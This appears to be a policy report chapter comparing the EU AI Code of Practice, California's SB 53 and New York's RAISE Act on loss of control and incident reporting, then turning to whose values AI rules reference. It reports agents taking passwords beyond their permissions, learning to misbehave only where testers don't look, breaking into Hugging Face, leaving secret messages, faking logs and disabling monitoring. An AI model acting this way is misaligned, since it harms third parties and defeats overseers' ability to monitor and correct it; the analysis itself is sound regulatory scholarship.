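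#### Reducing it (Commitment 5)

Safeguards must be appropriate and withstand attempts to defeat them. The provider chooses them from a list of examples or finds its own. It might keep passwords out of the agent's reach, add a monitor that blocks unauthorised changes, or first release the agent to a few vetted customers.

The provider might also train the agent to stop taking passwords, but the agent could then learn to avoid the behaviour only where testers look for it. Samwald and colleagues anticipate this difficulty. The provider must describe the limits of its safeguards, and they give the example of training on undesirable behaviour that makes later instances harder to identify.

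#### Reporting it (Commitment 7)

By the day of release, the provider must give the AI Office a Model Report. The provider can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The report must explain why the provider considers the risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how it decided to proceed. It must also describe how the provider intends the model to behave, including which principles take priority. The Office does not have to approve the report, so the provider can release the agent the same day it submits it.

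The report must contain all relevant test results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The agent took a password in 0.3% of trials, so five random samples would include such a case only about 1.5% of the time. An official would need about 1,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Office can ask for more samples, and the provider must include any record that "materially" informs the understanding of a risk. But the provider judges what is material, and the Office may not know it has a reason to ask for more.

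### Providers that set their own limits

Suppose two companies have the same coding agent. Both add a monitor that stops nine out of ten unauthorised actions, which cuts the rate from 0.3% of tasks to 0.03%. Company A accepts up to one such action in 1,000 tasks, so it releases the agent. Company B accepts only one in 10,000, so it does not release it. Both can comply with the code if each justifies its limit. If A's customers run a million tasks a week, the agent will still exceed its permissions about 300 times a week.

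The stricter limit is also much more expensive to check. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, company B would need about 30,000 test tasks without a breach. A company that sets a loose limit saves money on testing as well as on safeguards.

A provider can also revise its framework after seeing the results. It must record what it changed and why, and the framework must remain at least state of the art, but the chapter does not expressly prohibit the provider from loosening a limit.

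The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models could also let a misaligned model avoid outside evaluation. A provider can skip this evaluation if a new model scores no higher than a reference model on light benchmarks and the provider neither foresees different risk scenarios nor knows of a difference that would materially increase the risk. These benchmarks mostly measure ability, and a model retrained with a different reward may be much less aligned without being more capable. The provider may not know this because it has not tested for it. A model can also qualify as the reference because it was on the market before July 2025, even if it never went through the full procedure.

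Samwald and colleagues justify leaving so much open on the grounds that the best methods for making these models safe are still changing, and a provider that finds a better one should be able to use it. This is a fair argument about methods, since a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. It is less persuasive as a reason to let companies set their own limits, because each company gains from a limit that its own model can meet, and a regulator could set a minimum without prescribing how to test for it.

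A drafter who wanted to keep the flexibility could still require providers to:

1. include at least one propensity in the tiers for loss of control
2. fix each limit before testing the model, and give the AI Office advance notice of any later loosening
3. report how often the model exceeded its permissions or evaded a control, with enough samples to show the behaviour.

Whether anyone can measure a propensity well enough for this is a separate difficulty, and it affects the existing code too.

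### Voluntary, and not conclusive

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) confirms that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The chapter adds that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Office could therefore accept that company A followed every step and still find that it had breached Article 55, because the company's limit left too much risk.

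This qualification is the main legal check on limits that companies set for themselves. It also makes signing the code less attractive, since a company takes on detailed commitments without getting full protection in return. The law offsets this a little by requiring the Commission to take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

A signatory that breaks the code by skipping its scenarios also does not automatically break the law. The Office would have to show that the company breached Article 55. The company's framework would help prove this, because it records what the company thought adequate care required.

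### What changed between the drafts

The chairs' first draft, published in November 2024, listed loss of control and the automated use of models for AI research as separate systemic risks. The final text merges them by making a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models" a possible cause of losing control. The final definition of loss of control is also more useful because it names three things people must be able to do, and a tester can try each of them. The first draft referred in general terms to an inability to control powerful autonomous AI.

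Loss of control stayed on the compulsory list, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination to a list of risks that providers needed only to consider. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, and other legislators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, to object that this made assessing risks to fundamental rights voluntary. The final version includes non-discrimination as an example that providers must draw on when they compile their own list of risks, but they can conclude that it is not a systemic risk from their model. People worried about catastrophe and people worried about rights had campaigned together to bring general-purpose models into the Act, but those worried about catastrophe got more of what they wanted on this point.

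Companies pressed for a shorter, less prescriptive text. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained in February 2025 that its requirements were unworkable. Earlier drafts had included key performance indicators, which measure whether a company is meeting a commitment. Under the Act, codes of practice should include them "as appropriate", but the final chapter contains none.

The remaining numbers mostly measure effort. For example, the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and requires the five samples. An indicator for the coding agent might have been the share of tasks in which it exceeded its permissions. Without such an indicator, the Office cannot easily compare two providers or see whether a provider is improving.

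### The argument over "systemic risk"

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one institution's failure will bring down others. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow made a related argument about technology, that some disasters come from how the parts of a complex and tightly connected system interact, even when no single part fails badly.

The AI Act locates systemic risk mainly in the model. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The code lists chain reactions, which are central to the older idea of systemic risk, only as a "contributing" characteristic.

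Judged by that older scholarship, the definition leaves out important cases. A thousand modestly capable agents trading with one another could cause a crash that none could cause alone, and Article 55 would not apply to any of them. A developer could also argue that a tendency to evade correction is not a systemic risk under the definition. Signatories to the code cannot make that argument, because the code puts loss of control on the compulsory list.

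The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter defended a narrow reading of the definition. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that the core of the definition is a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. They warned that the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to update it or find a better measure.

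This is a good defence of the chapter's heavy demands, which would make little sense for a small company with an ordinary model, but it does not answer the objection about interacting systems. The definition does handle the spread of a single popular model well. If hundreds of businesses use the same coding agent, its tendency to take passwords affects all of them at once, which is close to what a financial regulator would call systemic.

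### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported in July that Meta had not signed at all. A year earlier, Kaplan had said Meta refused because the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, are not on the list either.

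Article 55 still binds Meta if it has a model in the systemic-risk category. Showing compliance without the code may take more work, but it lets Meta describe risks in its own terms. Signatories have promised to assess loss of control, but a company that hasn't signed could submit an assessment that hardly mentions it. The Office would then have to argue from Article 55 and Recital 110 that the assessment was incomplete.

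### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office. Its members include Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the code.

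The Office faced its first test before its powers began. In July, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

The first formal requests for information followed in August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of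 their training data. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named the recipients. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient. Virkkunen later confirmed in an interview with European news agencies, summarised in the Swiss article *KI-Angriffe*, that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, along with several Chinese companies that she did not name.

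#### Does Article 55 reach a model in testing?

Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the Act, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

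The Act's text partly supports each side. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that come from a model's development, a duty that would have little effect if the Act covered nothing before release. Article 2(8) also states that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The lawyers can reply that the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, and nobody planned for these agents to attack real companies. The case for the exemption also differs between OpenAI's two models, because only the more capable one was still unreleased.

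Under the official's position, the same test would be exempt if the provider contained the model and regulated if it did not, so the duty to assess the risk would begin too late for the assessment to help. A clearer rule would apply Article 55 once a model in training or testing can act on computers outside the provider's control. Signatories to the code already commit to assessing risk throughout development, with lighter tests at points they choose in advance, but a voluntary commitment cannot extend the scope of the Act.

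#### From questions to penalties

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. No fine or formal proceeding against a model provider had become public by early December.

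Campaigners want the Office to move faster. Before the Office's powers began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which was involved, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In a later open letter to EU leaders, Russell and other signatories asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

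That capacity depends partly on staff. When the chairs published the code in 2025, they supported a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself if the information it has received is insufficient. For the coding agent, the Office could run thousands of tasks and count the stolen passwords instead of relying on the five samples the provider chose to send.

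## Requiring disclosure and reports of lost control

The European AI Office can test a model itself if the provider's information falls short, but California's law on the most capable models gives officials no such power. It relies on what companies publish about their precautions and report about their failures. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works similarly. Both laws use ideas from research on control to define what a company has to report, so what officials learn depends largely on how those definitions are worded.

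### Why California chose disclosure

According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*, Governor Newsom convened a group of expert advisers after vetoing SB 1047, which combined a shutdown duty with yearly outside audits. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which sets out a "trust but verify" approach. Loring writes in *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* that the report's recommendations emphasise transparency, adverse event reporting, and legal thresholds that adapt over time.

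*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing such laws, explains that legislators face an "evidence dilemma". A rule written too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the expertise needed to resolve this dilemma, so a disclosure law lets them design their own precautions but makes them show their evidence, which officials can use to write a stricter law later. This approach also answered Newsom's objection to SB 1047, since the new law would collect the evidence he had found lacking.

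Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that pressure from the technology industry also weakened the law, and that it lost provisions on safety and liability. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so they had to change little to comply with a requirement to publish one.

### What SB 53 requires

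Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The law covers "frontier models", meaning general models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any source counts, so this test avoids the gap that the AI Kill Switch Act may leave for new models.

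A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, such as the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies and its use of outside assessors. The tenth subject, which is closest to the research on control, is catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

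Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report contains little more than the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company can include all this in the system card it already publishes with a model.

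A developer does not have to produce a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The word "any" is a weakness because a company that does fewer assessments has less to send. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments encourages companies to skip them or do them less rigorously unless the law sets minimum requirements.

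The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report can be very short. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain" description, and says whether the incident involved internal use.

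Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

Since companies decide whether an incident qualifies, their employees are an important check. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and update them every month on its response.

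### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state.

The amendment brought the act close to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it replaced a computing threshold for large developers with a revenue threshold, which AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* puts at $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. The final text omits outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowers the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety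 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The biggest differences are the deadline and the regulator. Pozza, Scott and White contrast New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days in their article on the final act. The two periods may also start at different points. According to Hochul's memo on the amendment, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours run from when the developer has determined that an incident occurred. California's 15 days run from discovery, so a company that spends a month deciding whether an event qualifies could report later in New York than in California.

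A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write rules under it, so New York could ask for more detailed reports without a new statute. It may need to, because New York's report form has the same four items that California requires, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. In California, by contrast, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services write rules only to accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's.

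### How the definitions treat ideas from the research

Arnold and Llerena find that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. The definition has four categories:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
3. loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
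4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer, under several conditions.

For the second category, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

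#### Loss of control

SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. An official could borrow the EU code's definition, but a company could propose a narrower one. Whatever the definition, the official must also show that the loss of control killed or injured at least one person. This category of incident has no exemption for testing.

If a model copied itself to an outside server and kept running there, but nobody got hurt, the incident would not meet this test. It would not fall into the second category either unless it caused catastrophic harm, even though the model had evaded its developer's control. The company might have to report the incident as deception, depending on how the model got out.

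Under this requirement, officials might not learn of repeated losses of control until someone is hurt. Suppose one loss of control in 500 injures someone, a rate invented for the example. After 80 losses of control, there would be an 85% chance that nobody had been injured, so the state would probably have received no reports in this category. Arnold and Llerena argue that companies should have to report loss of control and the theft of a model even when no harm results.

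#### Deceiving the developer

The fourth category requires no harm at all, which makes it the most useful of the four for early warning. However, an official has to establish that:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer, not merely against users
- it did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring
- this happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior"
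- the way it happened demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The second condition could refer to what the model was trying to do or only to the effect of its behaviour. The EU code's definition of deception avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on the effect. Under California's wording, a company could argue that an agent deleted a log entry because training had taught it to tidy up files.

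The exemption for testing is narrow. "This behavior" refers to the deception, so a company need not report a model that lies in a test of whether it will lie. The exemption doesn't apply if the same model falsifies its logs during a test of its programming ability. The Kill Switch Act's exclusion is much broader, since it covers structured testing of any kind.

The last condition causes the most trouble. The law doesn't give a baseline for the increase, and a company may be unable to judge the risk until it investigates. As Arnold and Llerena point out, incident reports are supposed to produce that information, so a company should not need it before reporting.

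#### Conduct that would be a crime if a human did it

The definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This lets a court apply familiar rules without deciding whether a machine can commit a crime. The idea resembles the concept of lawlessness in the EU code.

It doesn't fully solve the problem of intention. Theft usually requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property, and murder requires malice. A court would have to decide whether to assume the imagined human had such an intention or to look for something like it in the model. The problem doesn't arise for cyberattacks because the law lists them separately, without comparing the model to a human criminal.

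The conduct must also take place with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A company could point to an employee who was approving an agent's actions every few seconds. The state could reply that approving everything is hardly "meaningful" supervision, but the parties would be arguing about the quality of oversight before they reached the harm. That harm must exceed the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Testing is not exempt here either.

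### Triggers and deadlines compared

Under Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups the code with SB 53 because both set reporting deadlines according to an incident's severity.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, Commitment 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
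| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Death or injury | Any, if a loss of control or interference with weights caused it | As in SB 53 | Any death, or serious harm to health |
| Cyberattack that injures nobody | If property damage exceeds $1 billion | As in SB 53 | Any serious breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out |
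| Deception of the developer | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | As in SB 53 | Not a trigger by itself |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The EU periods start when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and they also apply if it suspects this with reasonable likelihood. The signatory must update its first report at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The American laws don't require later reports, although a California developer may amend its first one.

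All of these periods start when the company learns or decides something, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time. In August, OpenAI called for an amendment to SB 53 that would partly correct this. The amendment would require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

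### Applying the rules to the Hugging Face breach

Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. Of SB 53's four categories, therefore, only deception could apply.

The wording of California's AI law doesn't support the claim in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and nothing suggests it designed the test to find out whether they would deceive the company. Arnold and Llerena reach a similar conclusion.

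Their July analysis was less certain about the deception, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had hidden their actions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that they had. According to a summary by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is deception directed at monitoring, in the ordinary sense of both words.

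The remaining element is an increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. They note that almost any gain in a model's abilities raises the potential harm, and that a breach with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties. But the statute lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe. About 700 agents had joined such an attack while some records of their activity were false, and this is better evidence of increased risk than a high score on a hacking test.

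The state sided with OpenAI. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so his view doesn't settle whether OpenAI had to report once it knew about the logs.

The results under each set of rules are:

- **SB 53.** OpenAI arguably had to report to the Office of Emergency Services, but it had a reasonable case that it did not. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers, the deadline would have been 4 August. If discovery means learning of the deception, the deadline would have been later.
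- **RAISE Act.** OpenAI had no duty, because the act was not yet in force. The same breach in 2027 would raise the same doubts about the definition. If OpenAI decided on the day it identified its agents that the event qualified, it would have 72 hours. If it decided that the event did not qualify, the period would never start.
- **EU code.** OpenAI, as a signatory, had to send the AI Office a first report within five days, by 25 July, if the breach was serious. It very probably was, since the agents used stolen credentials to get into another company's servers.

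OpenAI had informed the European Commission before it announced the breach on 21 July, so it was within the deadline for a first report. The duty to report is firmer in the code than in the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, but the Act defines these by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. A provider that had not signed the code could argue that a cyberattack with none of these results was not a serious incident, and that the Act's exemption for testing also applied.

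Hugging Face had no duty to report under any of these rules, because it was the victim and not the developer. But SB 53 requires the state to accept incident reports from members of the public, so Hugging Face could have sent one before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but the article doesn't specify which of the bill's provisions would have applied. His stronger point may be about the audits SB 1047 would have required, since outsiders could investigate this breach only as far as OpenAI allowed. METR and its partner Redwood Research agreed to examine only 18 days of activity and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

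### Describing a policy without meeting a standard

The main criticism of these laws is that they require a company to describe its policy on misalignment but not to achieve any particular result. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no specific standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

The wording of a developer's framework would determine whether it could legally release the coding agent that took an engineer's password in 0.3% of its trial tasks. The release would break the law if the framework said the developer won't release an agent that exceeds its permissions in more than one task in 1,000, but not if it said the developer "considers evidence of misalignment" before release. Both wordings describe an approach, and in either case the developer could publish a transparency report that summarises the test results.

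The usual reply is that SB 53 makes a published promise enforceable. Before the law, a company could abandon its safety policy and face little more than bad publicity. Now the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to comply with its own framework or misleads the public about it. This would catch the first developer in the example. But it also makes a precise promise legally riskier than a vague one, so companies have a reason to replace numbers with general language.

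Developers can also withdraw a promise. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public may hear of the change only after the company has acted on it. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger points. SB 53 doesn't prevent companies from doing this. A minimum standard for a few serious behaviours, such as disabling a monitor, would limit how far companies could weaken their commitments. Requiring notice before a change takes effect would at least give officials time to object.

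Supporters also argue that disclosure gives regulators evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents structured transparency as a way to build the evidence base for later regulation without freezing the technology. Events in 2026 support the general idea better than they support SB 53's reporting system. Outsiders can't count the incident reports companies have filed, because the law exempts those reports from public records requests. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

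Most of what the state has made public came from an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report any of these incidents unless it involved injury or a serious deception.

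The state's two claims rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control over its experiments while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements of this kind if they concern catastrophic risk. The older laws don't require the state to prove a risk on that scale.

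The penalties are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, less than the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. The court might count violations differently. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits made from them. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

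The case shows that published evidence can help a regulator. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But using a company's disclosures against it may also discourage openness. OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit singled out his company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and he listed the technical reports OpenAI had published. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), however, reports that Bonta's office said it does not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

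Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, while reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that stay silent. A broader reporting duty on every large developer would reduce that disadvantage. They suggest keeping the burden low by using periodic reports, requiring only a simple first notice while a company is still dealing with an incident, and letting companies combine minor events in anonymous totals. They would also give agencies the power to investigate, because nobody can predict every question a serious incident will raise.

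From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymous totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Legislators should be careful about treating a low total as good news, because under the present definitions a developer could lose control of its agents dozens of times in a year without adding to the total.

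## Deciding whose values the rule refers to

California and New York let each developer write its own safety policy, and the EU's Code of Practice similarly lets each provider choose which human values to test for. A drafter who wants to limit this discretion has to name a reference outside the company that an official can use to judge a model's behaviour.

Research on human-compatible AI doesn't provide a ready-made answer to whose values a rule should refer to. The machine Russell proposes serves human preferences, but people want different things, and what one person wants may harm another. A rule also has to mean the same thing to every inspector who applies it. Drafters have four main options: individual preferences, fundamental rights, enacted law and values named by the state.

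### The best case for each reference

Individual preferences suit decisions that mainly affect the person making them. Someone planning a holiday knows better than any official what she wants from it, and a system that learns from her can keep up when she changes her mind. Combining many people's preferences is harder. Suppose three equal groups rank the ways a chatbot could handle a political question:

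| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Give both sides | Take a position | Decline to answer |
| Group 2 | Take a position | Decline to answer | Give both sides |
| Group 3 | Decline to answer | Give both sides | Take a position |

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer giving both sides to taking a position, two-thirds prefer taking a position to declining, and two-thirds prefer declining to giving both sides. Whichever option the rule adopts, two-thirds of people would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), including Russell, argued that social choice theory, which studies ways of combining preferences, should guide how developers use human feedback. But someone still has to choose the method and decide whose preferences count.

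Fundamental rights protect people whom a majority would outvote. Governments have already agreed to them in treaties and constitutions, and courts have spent decades working out what they mean in real disputes. These rights also leave people free to disagree about most other things.

The case for enacted law rests on how legislatures make it. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue that democratic lawmaking is more open and accountable than the way companies write rules for their models. Law is also more detailed than those rules, and a regulation that refers to it stays current because legislatures amend the law.

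Values named by the state are the easiest to turn into a test. Officials can write a list, check models against it and answer politically for its contents. A government also has a legitimate interest in specifying how the software it buys for its staff should behave. The weakness is that the people in power choose the list.

### China's core socialist values

China has gone furthest in naming values. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies, including the ministries of education and public security, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August that year. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a university or company that develops a model without offering it to the public.

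Article 4 requires those who provide or use these services to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve values, including democracy, freedom, harmony and patriotism, that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. The article also prohibits inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The requirement to uphold these values dates from the draft of April 2023. *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023) reported that the draft required generated content to embody them.

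Nobody can easily test whether an answer embodies harmony. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) in force since 1 November 2025, replaces the values with a list of 31 risks that a model should not produce. Eight of these risks, including separatism, "harming the national image", pornography, and false and harmful information, come under the heading of core socialist values. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

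The standard describes three tests of a model's answers:

| What the test measures | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of answers contain none |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
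| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

Evaluators should update each bank at least once a month. The last test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything political. Its questions cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. A model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or unhealthy content. Testing for needless refusals would be useful in other countries too, whatever values their rules refer to.

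The pass rates are averages, so a model could fail every question on gender discrimination and still pass both tests if it did well on everything else. The first bank needs only 50 questions on that subject, or 2.5% of the minimum total, and the bank of questions to refuse needs only 20, or 4%. A separate pass rate for each risk would catch such a failure.

These precise numbers have limited legal force. The Standardization Administration of China classes the standard as recommended. The 90% rate is in the main text, but the refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix "for reference". Providers still take a risk if they ignore the standard, because it supports the official registration of services that can influence public opinion. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce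 its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

### The US order on "unbiased" AI

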